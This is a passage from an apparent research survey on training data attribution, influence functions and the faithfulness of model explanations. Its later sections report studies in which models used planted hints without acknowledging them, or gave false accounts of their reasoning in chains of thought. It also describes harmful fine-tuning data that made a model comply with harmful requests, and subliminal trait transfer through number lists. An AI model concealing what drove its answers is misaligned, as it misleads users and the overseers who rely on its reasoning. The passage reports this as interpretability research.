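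Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured how much this matters. They compared the variance in a model's output from changing the seed with the variance from changing the training subset. The ratio *λ* was 3.43 for a small image network, 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, and 0.19 for the language model BERT on a question-answering task. (This *λ* has nothing to do with damping.) If *ρ* is the true correlation and researchers average *R* retrainings for each subset, the correlation they will measure is

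$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}$$

With one retraining per subset, a perfect method would score 0.48 on the image network and 0.85 on GPT-2. With five retrainings per subset, it would score 0.77 and 0.96, respectively. Some low published scores therefore partly reflect noise in the test.

Seed noise of this size would not explain EK-FAC's score of 0.26 on GPT-2. But the ratio also depends on how much data each retraining leaves out, because removing less data has a smaller effect. The values from one experiment may therefore not apply to another.

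There are two ways to address this problem. Vary and colleagues keep the usual aim of predicting the average model that would come from training on different data. They estimate the noise from as few as two seeds and correct for it. This gives the standard five-seed score with between a fifth and a half of the retraining. The estimates also have random errors, and averaging them over several trained models usually makes them more accurate.

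Ilyas and Engstrom instead fix the seed and try to predict how one particular model would have turned out with different training data. This is closer to what is needed to explain an answer, because the answer came from one model, which may differ from the average of several models trained the same way. The drawback is that part of a document's measured effect may be an accident of that run and would disappear if the model were retrained on the same data in a different order.

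### Tests on larger language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) make the most direct criticism in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, published in the Findings of the EMNLP conference in 2025. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which each have about 7 billion weights, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. They then compared two approximations of the influence function, DataInf and LiSSA, and gradient similarity with RepSim, which looks for training examples that produce similar internal numbers in the model.

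In one test, they mixed 20 harmful examples into the fine-tuning data, which was enough to make the model comply with harmful requests. They then checked whether each method's top-ranked example for a harmful response was one of the 20. These are the results for Llama-2-7B:

| Share of harmful examples in the data | DataInf | LiSSA | Gradient similarity | RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 97.5% |
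| 25% | 52.5% | 40.8% | 29.2% | 97.5% |
| 8% | 7.3% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 97.7% |

At 8%, the influence methods did no better than picking examples at random. On Llama-2-7B, they matched sentences that expressed the same emotion with 27% to 33% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for RepSim. Their accuracy on simple arithmetic problems was at least 98%.

These tests measure whether a method finds the examples the researchers expected to matter. The expectation is reasonable for the harmful examples, since fine-tuning on harmless data alone left the model safe. But this does not show which example mattered most for a given response, and Li and colleagues did not compare the scores with leave-one-out retraining. They did fine-tune new models on the examples each method selected, and the models trained on those RepSim selected did better on two of the three datasets.

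Li and colleagues offer three explanations for the failures. One is that damping makes the inverse Hessian almost the same in every direction, so it adds nothing to gradient similarity. This fits the finding that LiSSA and gradient similarity gave similar results. But the argument relies on the Hessian being nearly flat in most directions, and the documents' gradients probably lie mainly in the few directions where it is not. Another is that the gradients are unstable as fine-tuning converges, which agrees with what Bae and colleagues found about unfinished training.

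They consider the third explanation the most fundamental. Fine-tuning on harmful data and on harmless data moved the weights by the same distance, 0.13 on their measure, although only the harmful data made the model unsafe. They conclude that changes in the weights do not reliably reflect changes in behaviour. But the influence formula multiplies the shift in the weights by the query gradient, so two shifts of the same length can have very different scores if they point in different directions. The comparison of distances is therefore weak evidence against the formula.

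Other tests had better results. Kachler and colleagues used Pythia-1B, a model with a billion weights, to search for 66 toxic examples among 10,000. They measured average precision, which is 1 when all the toxic examples rank first. Gradient similarity scored 0.63 and a related method, LESS, scored 0.66, while RepSim scored 0.40. DataInf scored only 0.15, so some of the failures that Li and colleagues saw may come from their particular approximations. None of these tests included EK-FAC, SOURCE or MAGIC.

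Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA on 130 million tokens, mostly about biosecurity, and used MAGIC to score each token's effect on the model's performance on a biosecurity test. To check the scores, they removed the highest-scoring 10% of tokens and repeated the fine-tuning. This raised the loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. The result is good evidence that the scores can identify text that matters for a whole subject, at least in fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that they can identify the documents behind a single answer.

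Each such check on a model's original training requires another full training run. Sindlinger and colleagues retrained models from scratch, but they used GPT-2-type models and at most 5.6 billion tokens of data, and tested whether the top-ranked sentences contained the fact or grammatical pattern in question.

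## What the influential training documents turn out to be

Since 2022, researchers have read the training documents ranked as most influential on a model's answers. Some of the top documents state the answer, but many others mention only one of the names involved, or nothing obviously connected with the question. The list is rarely short, so a ranking for the Moon answer may include much more than a few astronomy pages that give the diameter.

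### Keyword search against influence

To test whether a method can find where a model learned a fact, researchers need facts whose origin they already know. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) obtained such facts by fine-tuning the language model mT5 on Wikipedia sentences and keeping the facts that the model got wrong before this training and right afterwards. They then tested whether each method could find the sentences that stated the fact among a few hundred candidates, including 100 that shared many words with the question and 100 that had the same answer.

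BM25, a keyword formula that does not use the model, did best, with a mean reciprocal rank of 78 out of 100. TracIn, which adds up gradient similarities at several points in training, reached 62 at most. Comparing the model's internal representations of the texts gave 64, and combining the two methods gave 68. The model-based methods scored lower than BM25 even though the test favoured them by giving them fewer wrong sentences to rank than a search of the whole collection would have.

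TracIn also did better with snapshots of the model from before fine-tuning (62) than with snapshots from during it (49), which is odd for a method meant to trace what the model learned in fine-tuning. Akyürek and colleagues suspect saturation, in which the gradients for a fact shrink once the model predicts it well, leaving little to measure. The result also suggests that the scores partly reflect how similar two texts are, regardless of what the model learned from them.

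BM25 lost its lead when the wording varied. A second test used facts about invented things with names like "entity-4", which other sentences called "IV-entity". TracIn's mean reciprocal rank was a perfect 100, compared with 88 for BM25. Of the ten sentences each method ranked highest, 99.5% were correct for TracIn and 52% for BM25. *FASTTRACK* (2024) also reports that BM25 did much worse after paraphrasing, while TracIn missed examples that supported a fact but framed the question differently. DATE-LM, a 2025 benchmark for attribution methods, found that no method was best at every task.

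### How many documents share the influence

In 2023, Anthropic researchers led by Roger Grosse applied influence functions to much larger models. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* estimates how much one more copy of a training passage would raise the log-probability of a response. A score of 1 means the response would become *e* (about 2.7) times as likely.

On a model with 52 billion weights, scores above 0.1 were rare, and no passage scored above 1 for any of the eight responses plotted. A passage with a score of 0.1 makes a response about 10% more likely. Raising the probability of an answer from one in a million to one half, an increase of 13.1 in log-probability, would take about 131 such passages, and most passages score far lower. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the model learned these responses from many passages.

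The influence was still uneven. On a model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the response. But 1% of 5 million passages is 50,000, which is too many to cite. The percentages are also rough because the calculation leaves out passages with negative scores, which might cancel some of the positive ones.

The kind of passage at the top changed with the size of the model. These are examples from the two sizes that Grosse and colleagues compared, with the influence scores in brackets:

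| Response | 810 million weights | 52 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index | Textbook passage naming the index (0.122) | Economics questions and answers naming the index (0.055) |
| Solution to a word problem about selling clips to friends | Legal text about clips in an elevator accident (0.411) | Explanation of a puzzle that adds up numbers of friends (0.081) |
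| Joke that Justin Bieber is Canada's prime minister and Nickelback the official band | Post about Nickelback's Grammy nomination (2.570) | Satire about Brexit on a Scottish island (0.096) |

The smaller model's passages often share little more than a word with the response, whereas the larger model's share a method or a style. For simple facts, however, the top 100 passages often contained the needed information at every model size. The examples are selective. Grosse and colleagues usually skipped passages whose influence came from only a few tokens, because these tended to look irrelevant. They do not know whether such passages really had an effect or are errors of the method.

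A passage had a significant influence only if the words related to the prompt came before the words related to the response. By this measure, a page saying "3,475 kilometers is the diameter of the Moon" would have had little influence on a model that answers "The Moon's diameter is 3,475 kilometers", even though the page supports the answer as well as any other.

### Influence without a statement of the fact

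Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the training data, so they may have missed more influential documents. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights on 365 million web passages, then used TrackStar to rank all the passages for each of 5,415 facts.

The researchers measured support and contribution separately. To measure support, they used an entailment classifier to check whether any of the first ten passages stated the fact. To measure contribution, they trained the finished model for one more step on a single passage and recorded how much the probability of the answer rose.

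| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the first ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko (semantic search) | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |
| Gradient similarity, lengths not equalised | 1.5% | 0.04 points |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that a reader could cite, but TrackStar was much better at finding passages that influenced the model. In a smaller collection of Wikipedia sentences, even the sentences labelled as stating the fact raised the answer's probability by only 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar chose.

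The test of contribution favours TrackStar because TrackStar ranks passages by their gradients, and a training step follows the gradient. The test also measures how much the finished model would learn from a passage, so a passage that mattered a great deal early in training could score near zero.

Chang and colleagues also examined what TrackStar's top passages contained. For facts whose two names appeared together in 100 to 1,000 training passages, close to 40% of the top ten stated the fact. Another 40% matched at least part of one of the names. The other passages were of several kinds:

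- For the answer that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have guessed an Ethiopian city from the first name.
- For the country of the Munich Symphony Orchestra, it was a record listing for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra.
- For a Dutch writer's native language, it said that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a sensible guess.
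- For the city where Cadillac was formed, it advertised a podcast about comics and the film character Happy Gilmore.

The first three passages could plausibly have helped, but the podcast looks like a mistake. Chang and colleagues found that irrelevant passages were often long or repetitive, probably because many weak similarities can add up to a high score.

Supporting passages became less common again for the most frequent facts (those with more than 10,000 passages). Some of these "facts" were faulty test items, such as which country "City" is in. Saturation may explain the drop for others. The Moon's diameter is probably one of these, so its ranking may be an especially poor guide to where the model learned it.

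As models grew and trained for longer, TrackStar found more passages that stated the fact being tested. Grosse and colleagues saw more abstract matches in their larger models, but the two findings are compatible because Chang and colleagues tested only facts. For a fact, a passage naming both of the things it connects is most useful, while a model writing a joke or doing a sum can draw on a style or a method.

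### Facts and procedures

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) compared these two kinds of question in models with 7 and 35 billion weights. When reasoning questions required the same procedure with different numbers, the documents' influence scores were positively correlated across questions, so a document that helped with one calculation tended to help with the others.

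An influential training document need not contain the answer. Suppose a model works out the Moon's diameter by recalling its radius and doubling it. A page explaining that a circle's diameter is twice its radius would help with this answer and thousands of others, even without mentioning the Moon, but it would be a poor citation for "3,475 kilometers".

The models relied more on specific documents for factual questions than for reasoning questions. Ruis and colleagues divided influence by the information in each answer so they could compare long answers with short ones. Individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, and that influence varied less from document to document, especially in the larger model.

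Even for factual questions, Ruis and colleagues found a document supporting the fact among the 500 most influential only 30% to 55% of the time, according to Sindlinger and colleagues. This may be partly because Ruis and colleagues searched a sample of the training data. If few documents state a fact, the sample may contain none of them.

### Models trained with and without the evidence

In all these studies, researchers judged the rankings partly by whether the documents looked relevant. Sindlinger and colleagues first checked that the documents had mattered to the model's answers. They trained a small GPT-2-type model on a collection of text, then another on the same text without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern. They kept only the test items that the full model got right and the other model got wrong, and used influence methods to look for the removed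 sentences. The training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

Each grammar item paired a correct sentence with a similar incorrect one, and each fact had a right answer and wrong ones. The researchers ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version than the incorrect one. This table gives the best result of three influence methods on the largest models:

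| What the researchers looked for | Example | Share of the first ten sentences that contained it |
|---|---|---|
| "There" with words of quantity | "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | up to 86% |
| Question structure, and words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | up to 30% |
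| Facts, in a collection of openly licensed text | Both names in one sentence | up to 35% |
| Facts, in Wikipedia | Both names in one sentence | up to 26% |

The figures for facts are low but far above chance, since most facts would appear in only a tiny fraction of the roughly 5 million sentences searched. BM25 found reflexives perfectly and matched the best influence method on question structure, but did worse on everything else. It did poorly on facts because subtracting one version's keyword score from the other's cancels the words they share. If the two versions are "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", "Paris" cancels and BM25 matches only on "France". It did much better when the researchers ranked sentences by the correct version alone.

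For Wikipedia facts, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. About 22% of the sentences had no finite verb, as in "Buenos Aires, October 23.", and most of these contained one of the right names. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to the step that scales every gradient to the same length, which makes a single name count for more in a very short text. Chang and colleagues had found this step essential because long irrelevant passages rank highest without it.

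Removing the supporting sentences reduced factual accuracy surprisingly little. Accuracy fell from 20.5% to 17.3% on the 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia, and from 18.8% to 15.1% on the 601 with enough support in the other collection. A fact counted as correct only if the model chose the right answer for all three wordings of the question.

These averages understate how much the answers changed. A score of 20.5% means that the full Wikipedia model answered correctly on about 660 facts. The other model failed on 261 of these, or 40%, but must have correctly answered about 158 others that the full model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the loss of competing answers. For example, removing "Warsaw" can make "Prague" the model's top answer for the Czech Republic. Chance probably played a part too, because the two models were trained on their data in different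 orders and the researchers trained only one of each. If so, some of the 261 losses were also due to chance, and the influence methods were right not to rank those facts' sentences highly.

The model still answered correctly for the other 60% of known facts after the removal. The filter may have missed some sentences, such as those that used an unusual name, and models can also guess from related facts. So for many facts, even the complete set of sentences naming both things was not necessary for the answer.

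### Why a document can look irrelevant

When a top-ranked document seems unrelated to an answer, the method may have made a mistake rather than found a hidden connection. Chang and colleagues saw how easily this happens when they tested TRAK. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.401 when it had to pick out the right sentences from 300 wrong ones, but only 0.001 when it searched 19.6 million sentences. Training on the sentences it chose slightly lowered the probability of the correct answer.

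The document may instead have helped indirectly. The best evidence for this comes from grammar. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, studied 15 grammatical patterns in models with about 67 million weights, trained on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each pattern, they found the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain it. They then retrained the model without those 60,000 sentences and tested it on new examples.

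Accuracy fell further than after removing 60,000 random sentences of the same length and with similarly common words. This was true for all 15 patterns and each of five starting models. The average extra fall ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences that BM25 selected lowered accuracy less. The influential sentences therefore mattered even though the filter detected the pattern in none of them.

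The chosen sentences met some of the structural conditions for a pattern 4.7 times as often as the random ones (the median across patterns). Sindlinger and colleagues give a similar example, in which "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

Dai and colleagues also compared the indirect evidence with direct evidence, meaning sentences that contained the pattern. For the five patterns with enough direct sentences, removing the indirect evidence did more harm. But they had picked the most influential indirect sentences and a random 60,000 of the direct ones, so this does not show that indirect evidence is stronger in general.

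Training data can indirectly shape a model's behaviour even when a reader would dismiss the data as irrelevant. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) took a model with a particular preference, such as a liking for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on these lists came to prefer owls as well, although the lists contained nothing about animals. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting weights.

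Thousands of documents may influence an answer so equally that their ranking means little. If the tenth document and the ten-thousandth have almost the same score, small errors in the scores determine which one an investigator sees. The investigator may then invent a reason why the tenth document matters.

Retraining the model without the top-ranked documents can help to distinguish these cases, which reading a single document can't do. If removing them changes the answer no more than removing random documents does, the method either picked the wrong documents or found only a few of many interchangeable ones. Removing a much larger group can show which. If influence is spread widely, removing enough of the top documents should change the answer more than removing the same number at random.

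### Correcting errors

A developer who wants to correct a wrong answer by deleting the page that contains the mistake may not find such a page. Chang and colleagues searched for the training passages that influenced 1,592 of their model's answers that had been marked wrong. For 28.5% of the questions, at least one of the top ten passages stated the model's answer, but many of these answers were correct. For instance, the model answered "actor" for Ricky Gervais when the test expected "comedian". For the other questions, none of the top ten passages stated the model's answer, and many matched only part of a name.

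In many of these cases, the model's answer seems to have been a guess. If so, deleting the passages would remove accurate text about other people and places, and the model might still produce the same answer from the remaining text. Adding clear statements of the correct fact would be a more sensible fix. Deletion is more promising when a distinctive error, such as the claim about the Olmo model's knowledge cut-off, appears in only a few documents.

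Rankings can still help a developer see what kind of mistake the model made. When the model said that the word "Présent" was English, one of the top passages was a web page that said "this entry is only available in English" over and over. The page doesn't say that "Présent" is English, but its high ranking suggests the model had simply learned to expect "English" in questions about languages.

### Paying authors

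A scheme that used influence scores to pay whoever wrote the top ten documents for each answer would often pay the wrong people. For example, the writer of the page on the California professor would earn money for a fact about someone else. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that wrong attributions could lead to unfair compensation or unwarranted blame.

Redundancy causes a problem even if the scores are perfect. When 1,000 training pages give the Moon's diameter, leave-one-out scores give none of them credit, and Shapley values give each page a thousandth of it. If 999 of the pages copied the figure from the remaining one, a reference work, that work still gets only a thousandth, because the calculation measures what the model learned from each text, not who established the fact. Someone has to judge whether originality deserves more credit, since measuring influence can't settle that.

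Authors could also exploit a method's weaknesses. If short texts score too highly, they could benefit from publishing thousands of lines like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues mention targeted manipulation of data as a risk of attribution more generally.

Payments to large groups of authors, calculated over many answers, would be easier to defend. In most of the combinations of pattern, method and training budget that Sindlinger and colleagues tested, sentences with the relevant pattern scored higher on average than other sentences, although the rankings for individual questions were unreliable. When a publisher's scores cover a million answers, random errors tend to cancel, but systematic errors, such as a preference for short texts, remain. A fair scheme would have to find and correct these first.

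### From single answers to a global account

Adding up scores over many questions also gives a global explanation of which documents shaped a model's behaviour. The influence formula makes this cheap. A document's score depends on the query gradient only through multiplication, so its average score over *Q* questions is

$$\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\Delta_d(q) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\nabla f(q,\theta^*)\right)^{\!\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(d,\theta^*)$$

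Researchers can average the query gradients across questions and score each document once against the average, instead of once for every question. A page on circles that ranks 5,000th for each of a thousand geometry questions might not be listed as a source for any single answer. It may still rank first against the average, because the pages that rank above it differ from one question to the next.

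Dai and colleagues used this approach. For each grammatical pattern, they averaged over several hundred pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. If *m* is the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the other, the loss for the pair is

$$\ell = -\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

The effect of each pair on the average gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + *eᵐ*), where *m* is how strongly the model prefers the right sentence. This is 0.5 when the model has no preference, but only 0.018 when *m* is 4, a strong preference. The ranking therefore mainly shows which sentences would strengthen the model's weak preferences. A plain average of log-probabilities would measure something different and could rank other sentences first.

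The researchers tested predictions from the global rankings by retraining. Removing the indirect evidence for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points when they removed the evidence for a different pattern. The effect on other patterns averaged 2.2 points when linguists put both patterns in the same category and 0.4 points when they don't. When the researchers grouped patterns by how many influential sentences they shared, without using any information about the categories, they recovered three of the five categories that contained more than one pattern.

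## What it takes for an explanation to reflect how the model worked

The retraining experiments by Dai and colleagues show that particular training sentences changed which grammatical patterns a model gets right, but not what the model computes when it prefers one sentence to another. Similarly, removing passages can establish that the Moon answer depended on passage A without revealing how the model found the figure there. Whether a link to A explains the answer depends on what an explanation has to describe.

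### Convincing and accurate explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers should test whether an explanation is faithful separately from whether it is plausible. If a developer trains a second program on human-written reasons to explain a model's decisions, the program will learn to write what a person would write, and nothing in its training ties those reasons to the model's computation. To show the harm this can do, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it.

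An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users do better at their task because they trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlights don't reflect how the model decided.

For similar reasons, they reject human ratings as a test of faithfulness. People who understood the model would not need the explanation, and people who don't can judge only whether it sounds right. Comparing explanations with human labels has the same flaw, because it rewards a method for finding what the model should have used rather than what it did use. The labels used to evaluate MIRAGE's citations had this problem.

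### What the tests assume

Researchers have no standard definition of faithfulness, so they have devised many different tests. Jacovi and Goldberg found that these tests rest on three assumptions:

- **The model assumption:** two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.
- **The prediction assumption:** on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar.
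- **The linearity assumption:** some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

Under the model assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make identical decisions. But programs can give identical outputs for different reasons. One program might compute *n*² by multiplying *n* by itself, and another by adding the first *n* odd numbers:

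$$3 \times 3 = 9 \qquad\qquad 1 + 3 + 5 = 9$$

The two programs give the same output for every positive whole number. A faithful method would give them different explanations and therefore fail the test.

The prediction assumption has a similar weakness. Under this assumption, it counts against a method if a small change to the input alters the explanation but not the answer. But a model might give the Moon's diameter from memory for one wording of a question and copy it from passage A for another, so a different explanation would be correct in each case.

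Some tests delete the words an explanation ranks highest and check whether the decision changes. These tests assume linearity, meaning that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. Passages A and B violate this assumption because each matters much less when the other is present.

### Degrees of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is an approximation, so it will differ from the model's reasoning on some inputs. Under a yes-or-no standard, every method fails because someone can eventually find such an input. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or group of inputs. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions. An explanation of the Moon answer could be right that the model copied the figure from A but wrong about which words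 led it there. It could still help a developer who only needs to know which passage to correct.

Researchers can't easily measure how closely an explanation reflects how a large model worked, because they don't have the true explanation to compare it with. A developer can record every number the network computes for an answer, but that record is as hard to understand as the network itself. Any shorter account has to leave most of it out, and what remains may not match a concept that people have.

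In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) add a cue to the prompt that changes the model's answers, so they know one thing that influenced the answer even though the rest of the process remains unknown.

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) built approximate explanations by giving each word of a short text a leave-one-out score and picking the word with the highest score. They then trained the model to name that word. On a sentiment task, the share of named words whose removal changed the classification rose from 12% to 30% for a model with 7 billion weights.

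The other 70% of the explanations weren't necessarily false, because a low score on a test like this can result from the limits of the test as much as from faults in the explanations. Most classifications stayed the same whichever single word was removed, so even the words with the largest measured effect changed the classification only 34% of the time. The trained model was therefore close to the highest score it could realistically get.

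### The argument from process

The main philosophical doubt about source links can be stated as a short argument:

1. An explanation of an output must describe the process that produced it.
2. A document is an input to that process.
3. A link to a document therefore does not explain the output.

A document is at most an input to the run that produced the answer or to the training that set the weights.

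The claim that every explanation must describe a process is much less convincing. Suppose investigators find that a house burned down because someone dropped a lit cigarette on the sofa. This explains the fire to the owner and the insurer without describing the chemistry of burning foam, but the claim implies that it isn't an explanation.

The philosopher David Lewis's *Causal Explanation* gives a reason to side with the investigators. It argues that "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history". The causes of a car crash may include an icy road, a bald tire, a drunk driver and a blind corner, each with causes of its own. People who name different ones as "the cause" need not disagree, since one may want to know who was to blame and another what to repair. The simplest way to explain an event is to name a cause, but one can also describe a chain of events or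 rule something out. By this standard, an experiment showing that the Moon answer stays the same without any passages partly explains the answer, even if nobody can find the training pages behind it.

Lewis's standard is easy to meet, perhaps too easy. The birth of the driver's grandmother is part of the crash's causal history. A doctor who says that opium puts people to sleep because of its "dormitive virtue" gives a little information, since this rules out the possibility that someone secretly gave the patient another drug. Lewis accepts these consequences and says that explanatory information varies in worth. Similarly, saying "the model learned it from its training data" almost never helps, even though it is true of a great many answers.

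The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* distinguishes tracing an event's causal history from describing the internal mechanism. A randomised trial can establish that a drug causes recovery without revealing how the drug acts in the body. Some philosophers think a mechanistic explanation should include as much relevant detail as possible, while others think leaving out detail can improve it. Doctors can use the trial's result whichever side is right. Editing passage A and rerunning the model is the same kind of experiment as the trial.

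The argument therefore counts only against the claim that a link explains how the model produced an answer. If passage A contained the misprint "3,457", a link that has passed a causal test can explain why the model wrote that instead of "3,475". A developer can also use the link to tell whether correcting A would correct the answer. The link doesn't show how the model picked the figure out of the passage, why it relied on the passage rather than its memory, or whether it would do the same with another question.

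### What models write about their own reasoning

One apparent way to learn how a model produced an answer is to ask the model. Researchers call a model's account of its own output a self-explanation. A related kind of text is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer. In *CoT Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model.

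In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave an early reason to doubt that a model's written explanation reflects how it reached its answer. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, the models changed their answers but did not mention these features in their explanations.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran a similar test on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that an expert favoured a certain answer, or an answer placed in what looked like the question's metadata. According to Young, when a hint influenced the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned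 it.

Young tested the same six types of hint on 12 open models with 498 questions, and counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer. The models acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the influential hints. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young suggests the rate was higher because his hints were more explicit and his judge defined acknowledgement more broadly, and that the model may also have changed since the earlier test. The choice of judge also affected the results within his study, with Claude Sonnet 4 finding acknowledgements in 69.7% of all influenced cases and a keyword search backed by three other models finding them in 82.6%.

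Some of the switches may also have happened by chance. Models switched to the target answer in 186 cases when Young only reordered the options to put it first. They switched in 650 cases when the hint was that they had chosen that answer before, and acknowledged the hint in only 35.5% of those cases. If 186 of the 650 switches had nothing to do with the hint, and the models rightly didn't mention it in those cases, the acknowledgment rate for the rest would be about 50%. This correction is rough, and would matter much less for hints that caused thousands of switches.

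Most users read only the final answer, and a keyword count found acknowledgements of the hint in only 28.6% of final answers, compared with about 87.5% of chains of thought. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 0% and 93%. Young thinks models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, but either way the user doesn't learn about the hint.

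Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, also found unmentioned biases when the prompts were ordinary questions without planted hints, though reasoning models generally did better than others.

### When the model needs to write the reasoning down

The hints in these tests are very simple, so a model can use one without writing anything about it. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examines whether this explains the omissions. METR gave a model mathematics problems that it had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to each answer. The answers were whole numbers and the problems were not multiple choice, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. Some of the 131 clues gave the answer directly, while others required the model to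 do a calculation or solve a puzzle.

METR collected 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning. A model plausibly failed both to show the steps and to mention the clue in only three of these runs. This standard is lenient because a run passes if the steps are visible, even if the model gives a false account of where they came from. For example, if the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a model passes if it writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and then adds 7. Under a stricter standard that required the model to mention the clue, models often failed, even with complex clues.

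The written reasoning still helped detect whether the model had used a clue. Another model, given the reasoning but not the clue, correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that did not. The experiment covered only three models, and METR used an unusual prompt to make them rely on the clues, which may have led them to mention the clues more often.

Copying "3,475 kilometers" from a passage is more like using a simple clue than a complex one, so a chain of thought could easily leave out where the figure came from. A model is more likely to write down its steps when it combines figures from several documents.

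### Predicting what the model will do

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, February 2026) reports a more favourable result with a different kind of test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation should help someone predict the model's answers to similar questions. In one of their tasks, a model reads a patient's details, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains its decision. A second model, the predictor, then receives the details of a similar patient who differs in one or two of them. It predicts the first model's decision for this patient twice, once without the explanation and once with it.

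The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

The gain is the share of the predictor's errors that explanations remove. If explanations raise its accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, the gain was 35.6%, and even a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have reached only 77.8%.

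The gain varied widely between subjects, with 42.8% for predicting diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men when swerving would have killed four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Explanations misled all five predictors in roughly 6% to 9% of cases for the leading models, and in about 15% for the smallest one.

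A good argument for an answer might help a predictor even if it has nothing to do with how the model decided. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer:

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
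| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations helped with prediction more than other models' explanations did, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But other models' explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the gain. Most of the useful information was probably general, such as that older patients are more likely to have heart disease. This information helps with prediction because the models weigh the evidence in similar ways.

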